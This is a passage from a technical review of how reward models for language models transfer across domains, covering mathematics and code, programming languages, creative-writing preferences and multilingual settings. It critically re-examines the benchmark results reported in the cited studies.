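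In the code study, Chen and colleagues did not report how well Qwen2.5-72B selects programs without any training on step labels, so their results can't show how much the mathematics data contributed. Equal scores for mathematics and code training could mean that both helped or that neither did.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a large study of reward models for code, shows why this baseline is needed. The models it tests include a general reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, and two that, judging by their names, are versions of it trained further on 100,000 mathematics or code examples. The original scores 71.7%, the mathematics version 70.3% and the code version 70.5%. Without the original's score, the similar results of the other two would look like excellent transfer from mathematics to code.

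The two studies also used different baselines. Zeng and colleagues tested whether mathematics-trained models beat a majority vote, while Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether they match code-trained models. A majority vote is a weaker baseline for programs than for multiple-choice answers, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

Scoring by steps may itself work poorly outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same 14 subjects to train process reward models, which score each step, and models that judge the whole solution. The process models had an advantage in mathematics but not across the wider set of subjects. The researchers attribute this to noisy step labels and errors that build up over long solutions. For example, if a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, each independently,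 a correct 10-step solution passes 60% of the time and a correct 30-step solution only 21%.

This can't fully explain the weak transfer, since VersaPRM also scores individual steps and does well. But results from process reward models may understate how much an ordinary reward model can learn from mathematical data. In the WorldPM experiments, for instance, training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board worked about as well for general chat as training on votes from the whole site.

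The kind of reasoning and the underlying model are therefore the most likely explanations for the disagreement, and the standard of comparison makes it look larger than it is. Testing Chen and colleagues' mathematics-trained model and the original Qwen2.5-72B on the 14 subjects would help to separate these two explanations.

### Code comparisons added to general data

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in the other direction, with an ordinary scalar reward model. They trained a policy on 24,000 programming problems, kept the programs it wrote during training, and ran them on test cases. They then built preference pairs, each with a chosen program that passed every test and a rejected one that failed at least one. This produced 52,574 pairs, and they added some in which the rejected program solves a different problem.

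The resulting reward model, CodeScaler, scored higher on RM-Bench than the general reward model SkyworkRM-8B, and its gains were not limited to code. The last two columns give the gains for smaller versions of CodeScaler over Skywork models of the same size.

| RM-Bench | SkyworkRM-8B | CodeScaler-8B | Gain, 8B | Gain, 4B | Gain, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 | +2.4 | +2.2 | +4.8 |
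| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.9 | +4.9 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 | +3.3 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Safety | 96.5 | 96.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Easy level | 91.8 | 92.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Normal level | 85.5 | 87.9 | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Hard level | 67.0 | 71.8 | +4.8 | +4.8 | +7.0 |

According to their appendix, Zhu and colleagues started CodeScaler from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is also the model they compare it with. Skywork's team had already trained its reward models on 26 million pairs, mostly not about code, so the new code pairs make up only about 0.2% of the preference data behind CodeScaler. Zhu and colleagues call the gains in chat and mathematics surprising because CodeScaler "was trained only on code", but the experiment shows the effect of adding code comparisons to a strong general reward model, not transfer from code alone.

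Models closer to that case do much worse. AceCodeRM-7B, another team's reward model for code, scores 66.7% in chat and 65.3% in mathematics. The model trained only on the code part of HelpSteer3-Preference also scores below SkyworkRM-8B in both. These models differ from CodeScaler in too many ways for a strict comparison, but their scores provide no evidence that code comparisons can replace general ones.

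The gain in mathematics looks real, since it appears at all three sizes and 4.9 points is about 26 questions. The chat gain also appears at every size, but that section is much smaller, so 2.4 points is only about three questions. Zhu and colleagues did not give SkyworkRM the same amount of further training on other verified pairs, for example in mathematics, so the benefit may come from reliable labels in general rather than from code.

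The improvement may also come partly from a weaker preference for elaborate answers. The gains are largest on the hard level, where such a preference lowers accuracy. When both answers have the same style, the smallest model's accuracy barely changes, but the 8-billion-parameter model gains 2.4 points, so it did get better at finding errors. It still had a preference for length. The incorrect programs it ranked first were on average 28% longer than the correct ones it ranked first.

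On code, which CodeScaler was built for, policies trained from Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 29.3% across four benchmarks with SkyworkRM as the reward model and 38.6% with CodeScaler. A syntax check and a rescaling of the scores, which also work with SkyworkRM, account for 2.7 points of that difference. Zhu and colleagues did not use CodeScaler to train a policy for chat or mathematics, so the evidence of transfer to those fields comes from RM-Bench.

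Other work gives mixed support for transfer from code to mathematics. *CodePMP* (2024) trained first on code preference pairs and then on reasoning data, and found higher accuracy on reasoning tests. But *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained small language models to choose among several answers, found that training on code did little for mathematics, although training on mathematics improved the selection of programs. The paper attributes this to tests for programs, which are often incomplete and so count some faulty programs as correct.

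Zhu and colleagues' results make that explanation plausible. When they built CodeScaler from a dataset with machine-written tests instead of carefully verified ones, the policies trained with it solved 11.6% of Codeforces problems instead of 16.0%. The quality of the tests may therefore decide whether code data helps in other domains. However, formal exercises with perfect labels do not guarantee good transfer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a process reward model on 20,000 artificial problems in symbolic reasoning. Its score for finding errors in mathematics improved clearly but remained poor, rising from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100.

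### From one programming language to another

CodeScaler's programs were in Python, and its benefit in other programming languages was small. When it picked the best of eight programs, it beat SkyworkRM by 1.9 points in Java and by less than one point in C++ and Go, and the two tied in JavaScript.

Paul and colleagues tested transfer between programming languages more systematically. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages and covers correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model four times, each time on 50,000 pairs from a different set of languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

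| Tested on | All eight languages | High-resource languages | Python only | Java only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 84.6 | 82.5 | 72.1 | 80.3 |
| C# | 82.9 | 81.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| C++ | 83.6 | 82.3 | 69.8 | 79.6 |
| Go | 88.0 | 83.8 | 72.6 | 75.4 |
| Java | 87.1 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 87.9 |
| JavaScript | 83.6 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Python | 85.2 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| Average, including Ruby | 85.3 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 81.4 |

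Java, C, C#, C++ and Go are statically typed, so the kind of value a variable can hold is fixed before the program runs. In dynamically typed languages such as Python, JavaScript and Ruby, it can change as the program runs. The Java model does better than the Python model on every statically typed language, and its lead is 3 to 10 points on those other than Java. The Python model does better on the dynamically typed languages, but it leads by only 1.3 points on JavaScript.

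The Java model transfers better to Python than the Python model does to Java. The Java model scores 4.6 points below the Python model on Python, while the Python model scores 14.4 points below the Java model on Java. The Python model's scores range from 69.5% to 86.0% across languages, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all four models. The Python model also scores below the general Skywork reward model of the same size on every statically typed language. The Skywork model reaches 77.5% on C++ and 84.5% on Java.

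Training on all eight languages gives the best average, but it beats training on the high-resource languages by less than half a point. The comparison with Python alone is more useful to a developer. With the budget fixed at 50,000 pairs, replacing some of the Python pairs with other languages lowers performance on Python by 0.8 points and raises it on the statically typed languages by 12 to 15 points. Differences other than language may explain some of this. If the Python and Java pairs contain different proportions of security fixes and speed improvements, for example, the models will also have learned different criteria.

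Accuracy depends heavily on which of those criteria the training pairs cover. A version trained only on correctness pairs is 90.3% accurate on correctness but 58.8% on speed, while one trained only on speed pairs reaches 82.7% on speed. Reward models trained on mathematics are also much less accurate on criteria other than correctness. AceMath-72B-RM scores 84.8% on the correctness of code and between 53% and 62% on the other four criteria.

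The same limit affects CodeScaler. On this benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 79.1%, compared with 80.0% for the Skywork model it started from. The two are level on correctness, but CodeScaler is 3.4 points worse on speed and 1.6 points worse on readability. CodeScaler is better than the Skywork model at finding correct solutions to programming-contest problems, which resemble its training data. Developers who need correct programs could use either mathematics or code data with some confidence, but those who also care about speed or readability need comparisons that reward those qualities.

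## Creative writing

Unlike mathematics and code, creative writing has no correct answers. Two readers may agree that two stories have no mistakes and still disagree about which is better. A reward model trained on general chat may have learned to score errors lower and complete answers higher, but that isn't enough to decide between the stories. Two benchmarks measure how well reward models predict such preferences. WritingPreferenceBench uses the judgements of trained annotators, and LitBench uses votes on Reddit.

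### Pairs without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers. The prompts cover 51 kinds of writing in eight genres: fiction, poetry, scripts, role-play, humour, non-fiction, promotional texts and functional documents such as cover letters. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

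Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored answers from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative. Two answers became a pair if their scores differed by at least one point, at least two of three annotators ranked them in the same order, and they passed a check for other differences, such as a large gap in length.

The chosen and rejected texts are only loosely matched for length. Chosen English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. The scoring guidelines also cover logical structure, meeting every requirement in the prompt and, for non-fiction, accuracy, so some rejected texts may be worse for reasons that have little to do with taste.

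The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

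Ying and colleagues summarise these results as 52.7% for scalar models and 81.8% for generative ones. The 52.7% is an average over four models and both languages, but the 81.8% is one model's score in English. The average for the three generative models over both languages is 64.6%, which is 12 points above the scalar average rather than 29.

Even that gap depends heavily on RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports its accuracy on the English pairs as 59.8%, 22 points below the original figure. A general difference in test procedure is unlikely to explain the drop, because the paper's figure for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version, 57.4%, is close to the original 56.8%. If 59.8% is right, the generative average falls to 60.9%.

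The scalar average also has problems. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its score is weak evidence about general preference data. Its English scores are also identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. RM-Mistral scores 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, which is far above chance and level with a generative model twice its size.

Scores also vary a lot between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scores 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. All but one of the Chinese poetry scores are consistent with a test set of 11 pairs, of which AceMath would have got two right and Skywork-Gemma nine. With so few pairs, the score of a model that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the most extreme scores are weak evidence that reward models have learned different rules for different genres.

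The 14 general language models that Ying and colleagues tested as judges averaged 53.9%, and those built for reasoning did no better than the others. This counts against the paper's conclusion that judging taste may require written reasoning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 68.7% and 62.5%.

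### Reddit stories balanced for length

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 or later, and the training set has 43,827 pairs of older ones. Every story has at least ten upvotes, and the two vote counts in a pair differ by at least 25%. As in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the chosen story is always the one posted later.

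The chosen story was longer in 65% of these pairs. Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some so that, within each group, the chosen story was the longer one about half the time. Preferring long stories therefore gives a model no advantage on the test.

| Model | LitBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to choose | 58 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to choose | 70 |
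| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to choose | 73 |
| Scalar reward model trained on LitBench | 78 |
| Generative model trained on LitBench, verdict only | 78 |
| Generative model trained on LitBench, reasoning first | 72 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best general-purpose judge, but small models trained on the forum's own votes did better. Training the generative model on GPT-4.1's explanations, so that it wrote out its reasoning before judging, made it worse.

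The votes reflect one community's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, and that grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing ones. Annotators with a scoring guide might prefer different stories.

To test whether the forum's taste carries over to machine-written stories, the team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers compared the stories the scalar model ranked best and worst. They preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Some of that taste seems to transfer, but the result is modest given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest to tell apart.

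### Missing information or easier cues

Scalar reward models' low scores on WritingPreferenceBench have two obvious explanations. General preference data may contain no information about literary taste. Or it may contain some, but the models instead learned easier cues, such as errors and length, which the benchmark removes or weakens.

The LitBench results are hard to reconcile with the claim that general data contains no such information. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing reward models on LitBench. UltraRM-13B, a scalar model trained on general preferences, scored 69.8%, and the generative RM-R1-14B scored 65.1%. LitBench balances length, so length can't explain these scores. In *RM-OPD*, too, reward models trained only on mathematics, code and safety scored well above chance on one set of creative-writing pairs.

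But these scores may come more from the underlying language models than from the preference data. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters reached 67.0% on LitBench before any of the preference training in *EnGRICH*. Language models are trained on a lot of fiction and criticism, and could have learned something about what readers like from that alone.

LitBench also shows how an easy cue can interfere with learning taste. Fein and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter scalar models on larger, less filtered sets of up to 1.03 million Reddit pairs. Without length balancing, accuracy levelled off at 70%, lower than that of the model trained on the balanced pairs, and the model usually preferred the longer story. The extra pairs presumably contained plenty of information about taste, but length was easier to learn.

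On WritingPreferenceBench, however, a bias toward longer texts should have raised scores, since the chosen texts are longer on average. If easier cues explain the low scores there, the main ones must be something other than length, such as factual errors or ignored instructions. The lack of improvement on subjective tests in the WorldPM experiments fits either explanation.

A developer could test these two explanations by making two training sets of equal size from the same general preference data. One would be a random sample, and the other would contain only pairs matched for correctness, length and formatting. The developer would train the same scalar reward model on each set and test both on WritingPreferenceBench. If the matched pairs raised accuracy, the general data contained information about taste that easier cues had hidden. If both models did no better than the original language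 model when prompted to choose, general data probably contains little information about taste. Neither benchmark's paper reports such a test.

### Scalar and generative models on the same writing pairs

Training both kinds of reward model on the same writing pairs can show whether scalar models can learn literary taste at all. Fein and colleagues in effect did this, and both kinds reached 78%.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rewarding Creativity*. They trained scalar and generative reward models from the same Qwen2.5 language models, then tested them on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters.

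| Underlying model | Scalar (%) | Generative, first stage (%) | Generative, after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| 14 billion | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| 32 billion | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

The generative models first learned from about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini 2.5 Pro explained why one story was better and agreed with the screenwriters. The scalar models had to infer the reasons for a preference from the labels alone, and may have needed far more of them. Screenwriters labelled only about 4,000 training pairs, a tenth of what LitBench provides, and language models labelled the rest. These results also show that a scalar model can score close to 50% after training on stories, so a similar score on WritingPreferenceBench is not in itself evidence against general data.

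The gap affected the stories that policies wrote. Human judges preferred stories from a policy trained with the generative reward model over those from one trained the same way with the scalar model 62.7% of the time.

Two other results do little to settle the question. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model that first writes criteria suited to the prompt, such as suspense for a thriller. It reached 80.7% on LitBench, but it started from Qwen3-8B, a newer model than those Fein and colleagues used, so its lead of nearly three points may not come from the written criteria. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) found that scalar models did better on writing. The best scored 67.7%, compared with 62.4% for the best generative model in their main comparison. But each prompt in their test describes the style it calls for, so the test measures how well a model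 follows a request.

These experiments give no general reason to rule out scalar models for creative writing. A developer with tens of thousands of preference pairs can reasonably start with a scalar model. Written explanations may be worth the extra resources when there are only a few thousand expert labels.

### Reward models for stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of training on story preferences most clearly. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models ranked most of the stories, and people checked the rankings. People ranked the stories themselves when the models strongly disagreed.

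| Model | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| QRM-Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 |
| WQRM | 24.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 66.3 |
| StoryReward, from Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 |
| StoryReward, from Qwen3-8B | 75.0 |

Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward, a scalar reward model, on about 100,000 story pairs. Its Llama version scores 30 points higher than a Skywork reward model built on the same language model, so the training data must matter a lot.

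The general reward models differ widely in accuracy. QRM does much worse than chance, so it has learned something that conflicts with the StoryRMB labels. This suggests a shift in criteria rather than a lack of information. WQRM learned writing quality from edits to text but scores no better than chance, so even preferences about writing may not transfer to stories.

StoryReward may also have learned to prefer human writing as a shortcut. In about 30,000 of its training pairs, the chosen story is a human original and the rejected one is a language model's rewrite, for example with a new ending. Xia and colleagues report that general reward models tend to favour machine-written stories over human ones, and that StoryReward does better on such pairs. But in the benchmark pairs that test this, the human story is always the right choice, so a model could do well on them just by recognising human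 writing.

A best-of-16 test avoids this problem because Llama-3.1-70B wrote all the stories. Human annotators ranked the 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and StoryReward picked a worse story than the competing reward model in fewer than 30% of cases. Specialised reward models can also help in training. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 64.4 on a general writing benchmark when trained with a writing-specific reward model and 61.2 when trained with a general Skywork model.

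### From writing back to general chat

Researchers have hardly tested transfer in the other direction, from creative writing to general chat. The papers on LitBench, StoryReward and the two generative story models report accuracy on writing preferences, but they include no test of whether the same reward models got better or worse at judging general chat.

The closest evidence comes from a policy, Qwen3-8B, which Wei and colleagues trained using a reward model that had been trained on Reddit stories and Chinese greetings. On WritingBench, the policy's score rose from 73.7 to 80.8 for literature and art, from 77.5 to 83.2 for academic and engineering texts, and from 77.6 to 83.1 for politics and law. Preferences about stories may therefore help with more formal writing. However, the training also rewarded suitable length and planning, and they did not compare their reward model with a general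 one, so the gains may have little to do with the story preferences.

*EnGRICH* includes LitBench pairs in a general training mixture of 60,000 pairs, which also covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. With ordinary reinforcement learning on this mixture, Qwen3-4B improved from 69.9% to 73.8% on RM-Bench but only from 62.8% to 63.3% on LitBench. The full EnGRICH method, which also uses human critiques, raised the LitBench score to 65.7%. Wei and colleagues trained the same language model on only LitBench and the greetings, and reached 79.6%. The training methods differ, but including some writing pairs in a general mixture does not guarantee good literary judgement.

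No reported variant leaves out only the writing pairs, so their effect on the chat scores is unknown. Two baselines trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference lack the writing pairs, but they also lack the mixture's other sources. Retraining with the same number of general pairs in place of the writing pairs would measure the effect directly.

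## Target domains without preference labels

Developers often have text from a target domain but no preference labels, for example thousands of questions in Thai with answers that nobody has judged. They can apply a reward model trained on another domain unchanged, adapt it using the unlabelled text, or have a stronger language model supply preferences. Researchers have studied the first option mostly across languages, because translation changes the language of a preference pair while leaving its content roughly the same.

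### Reward models from another language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to improve a policy in another. They tested summarisation in six languages and open-ended chat in three, using multilingual language models and human ratings. The reward model either selected the best of several answers or, for summaries, guided reinforcement learning. For some language pairs, human judges preferred the new answers to the original policy's more than 70% of the time.

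A reward model from another language sometimes produced a better policy than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a reward model is harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but a German reward model is unlikely to overrate the same words. The direct evidence for this is weak, since a simple formula based on word counts predicts a reward model's scores only slightly better when the model scores text in the language it was trained on (R² of 0.65 against 0.63).

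They also tried machine-translating the source preferences and training a reward model in the target language. Policies using these models won 57.5% of comparisons with the original policy, against 58.8% for untranslated reward models, so translation brought no benefit. However, some of the chat reward models were less accurate than a rule based only on length, so part of what transferred may have been a length preference.

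In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured reward model accuracy more systematically. They translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a separate reward model on each version. They did this with two 3-billion-parameter language models and tested the reward models on translated versions of RewardBench. The table shows the English reward model's lead over the target-language one in percentage points, averaged over the two underlying models.

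| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.6 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +6.2 | +3.5 |
| Italian | +6.9 | +3.6 | +1.5 | +6.3 | +4.6 |
| Korean | +1.3 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +12.6 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −12.6 | +3.6 | +2.0 | +21.8 | +3.7 |

Hong and colleagues put the average lead of English reward models at 3 to 4 points and call English a "lingua franca" for reward models. But most of that lead comes from the reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code. Without that section, the lead is about 1.5 points. The Chinese reward models are also much better than the English ones at judging ordinary Chinese chat.

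Translation may explain the pattern, because only the English reward models learned from the original text, and machine translation can easily garble a program or a formula. The results therefore show that original English pairs are a better source than machine translations of them, but not that they are better than comparisons written and judged by Korean speakers.

Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote four answers to each translated prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and they trained the policy on those pairs. In all four languages, labels from the English reward model worked at least as well as labels from the target-language one.

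### Shared representations and translated tests

The usual explanation for this transfer is that a multilingual language model represents the same content similarly in different languages, so a scoring layer fitted to English answers can also score Spanish ones. Hong and colleagues add that training on English preferences changes the original representations least.

To test this, they fed each reward model the same passage in five languages and put the five hidden representations into a matrix, one per row. They then calculated

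share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where σ₁ to σ₅ are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. If all five rows are identical, the share is 1. If they have equal length and point in unrelated directions, it is 0.2. A rising share means that the model is losing the distinctions between languages. The English reward models stayed closest to the original language model, and the Korean ones moved furthest from it. This fits the explanation, but errors in the translated training data could have caused both the change in representations and the lower accuracy.

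Translating a test can also make it less reliable. ArmoRM-8B, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues tested, scores 90.4% on the original RewardBench, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. Some of that loss may come from translations that removed the difference between the two answers. If the reward model is right half the time on such pairs and does as well as in English on the rest, translation alone could explain the Spanish score by spoiling about a quarter of the pairs, and the Chinese score by spoiling about half. Half seems too many, so much of the loss in Chinese probably comes from the reward model itself.

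Tests of language models show similar gaps that are hard to attribute to the language itself. *Mind the Gap... or Not? (2025)*, a paper on how translation errors skew multilingual results, reports that GPT-5 loses 17.6% in French on a task that leading models solve almost perfectly in English. A flawed test is a likely cause, because French is so common in training data.

Even a perfect translation leaves out much of what matters to native speakers. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) point out in *MENLO* that translated tests favour "translationese", the slightly unnatural style of translated text, and rarely cover local matters. Their dataset contains 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, judged by native speakers. One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in a particular country. The best answer depends on local manners, so changing the language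 here also changes the criteria for judging it.

### Languages where transfer weakens

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a generative judge on English pairs alone and tested it on all 47 varieties. It did worse than the same language model without preference training. Training on every variety raised accuracy from 57.1% to 60.0% on a test where the judge must also recognise ties.

This is the clearest evidence against relying on English, but the comparison may be uneven. The training set has about 100 pairs per variety, so the English-only judge was probably trained on a few hundred pairs, while the other judge was trained on more than 4,000. Training a judge on 4,000 English pairs would show how much of the failure comes from the language.

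*mR3 (2025)* supports the same conclusion for generative reward models. Earlier models trained only on English scored best on the English RewardBench but fell behind on three multilingual tests, and training in many languages narrowed the gap. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference had already shown that transfer can also go from other languages to English.

Transfer nearly disappears when the underlying language model performs poorly in the target language. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India, and checked the translations by hand. Two existing reward models averaged about 53% accuracy across these tests. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, the 8-billion-parameter model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe answer higher in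 Bodo (−2.45 versus −3.64).

Ghosal and colleagues improved the scores without retraining the reward models. Their method inserts a few good and bad answers from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, before the prompt. A separate search model learns which examples help most. Average accuracy rose to about 65%. The search model still needs target-language answers marked as good or bad, so the method reduces the need for labels without eliminating it.

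Work on other kinds of models suggests that English is not always the best source, even when transfer works. *GRPO Beyond English (2026)* trained policies by reinforcement learning in many languages and found substantial transfer, but less to Swahili and Telugu. For two of its models, Bengali was the best source for Chinese. English training can also damage an ability a model already has. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence (2026)*, training on English retrieval data cut a model's Tamil retrieval accuracy from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its English accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

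A developer could instead translate each answer into English before scoring it, as *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment (2025)* describes. The reward model then works in the language it handles best. But translation may remove clumsy grammar or an overly familiar tone, which a reward model for Thai or Korean should detect.

### Making source and target indistinguishable

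Unlabelled target text can help a reward model adapt before use. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method that adds two small networks, or heads, to one language model. The reward head learns from source preferences in the usual way. The critic head learns to distinguish source texts from target texts, while the language model learns to prevent this.

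The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. On a line, for example, moving points at 0 and 1 to 3 and 4 takes 3 units per point, so the distance is 3. If d(x, y) is the critic's output for a prompt and answer, the combined loss is

L = −mean log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λW

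W = mean of d over source texts − mean of d over target texts

The first term covers only the labelled source pairs. The critic is trained to maximize W, while the language model is trained to minimize L, and therefore W. An extra penalty stops the critic from increasing W just by scaling up its outputs. Once training settles, the representations should no longer show which domain a text comes from, so a reward head trained on the source can be applied to both domains.

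Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings with a 2-billion-parameter language model. The first three rows give pairwise accuracy as a fraction, and the last gives the rank correlation with human essay scores.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit answers → original posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
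| 10 labelled safety pairs → the rest of the dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Fragments of student arguments → full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

Across languages, DIAL does as well as a reward model trained on target labels. Training the language model to predict the same unlabelled text did not help (0.617), so the benefit comes from matching the domains rather than from seeing more Korean or Thai. But the setting is unusually favourable because the target text is a machine translation of the same Reddit collection, which means nearly every target answer probably has an exact counterpart in the source.

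In the essay setting, which is closer to a real change of domain, DIAL recovers only about a seventh of the difference between training on source labels and training on target labels. A simpler method, the imitation loss that Cheng and colleagues used for their personas, does slightly better, at 0.562.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to address response shift, the change in a policy's answers as it learns. After each round of reinforcement learning, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers, using them as unlabelled target text. The policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts, though the experiment used only a small set of questions about when to refuse.

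DIAL seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' explanation of transfer. They found that reward models did worse when the representations of different languages became too similar, while DIAL trains the representations of two languages to be indistinguishable. Their explanation may be compatible with DIAL if the training mainly removes differences that don't affect answer quality, since DIAL's reward loss still has to separate chosen from rejected answers. Measuring the singular-value share before and after DIAL training would help settle this.

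### When the difference between domains matters

Removing the difference between domains is harmful if the criteria depend on it. In the earlier example of homework and voice assistants, a reward model had to distinguish the two kinds of prompt to predict whether users wanted detail. Perfect matching would erase that difference, and the reward head would apply the homework criteria to voice answers. The same would happen with a reward model transferred from general chat to medicine, where a warm tone must not outweigh a safety violation.

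Wu and Choudhury's theory rules this case out by assuming one true scoring function for both domains. It gives the bound

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

where K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar texts. Even with a single scoring function, a small W is not enough, because the critic compares texts without knowing which answers are good. If the language model placed good target answers where the bad source answers are, and the reverse, W could be close to zero while the reward model got almost every target pair wrong. The proof overlooks this possibility, though Wu and Choudhury discuss a version of it among the method's limitations. Their example is a puzzle about finding the odd one out. A model trained to find a vegetable among fruits may learn to pick whatever is not a fruit, then fail when it has to find a fruit among vegetables.

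Different proportions of good and bad answers can force such a mismatch. Suppose half of the source answers are careful and half careless, but 90% of the target answers are careful. To make the two sets look the same, the language model would have to represent careful answers as careless in at least 40% of the target set. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing source and target texts of similar quality, but checking the result still requires some labelled target pairs.

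Matching therefore works best when the text itself changes, such as to a new language or informal spelling. Model merging also works without target preferences, but it needs a language model already trained on the domain. Neither method can give the reward model new criteria for judging responses.

### Preferences from a stronger model

A stronger language model can supply criteria for the target domain if its preferences suit that domain. Karouzos and colleagues tested this approach, which they call pseudo-labelling, on three changes of domain: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence. They compared five preference-training methods on two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

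The stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes new answers to the target prompts rather than labelling existing pairs. Each new answer becomes the chosen answer in a pair, with the dataset's original answer as the rejected one. A reward model could get all these pairs right by recognising Llama's style.

Pseudo-labelling raised target performance sharply. With DPO, Llama's news summaries beat the human reference in 58.1% of comparisons when all preferences came from Reddit, and in 78.5% with pseudo-labels for news. With pseudo-labels for Reddit posts instead, the win rate reached only 62.9%, so most of the gain came from using target prompts and only about 5 points from the stronger model's better writing. The gap between source and target win rates narrowed from 31.8 to 17.3 points.

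These experiments evaluate policies, and only two of the five methods, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, train a separate reward model. The table shows the percentage of OLMo's answers in the target domain that an AI judge preferred to the reference.

| Training | News summaries | Cooking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, with a reward model and PPO | 41.7 | 58.2 |
| Source data, with a reward model and GRPO | 42.8 | 58.3 |
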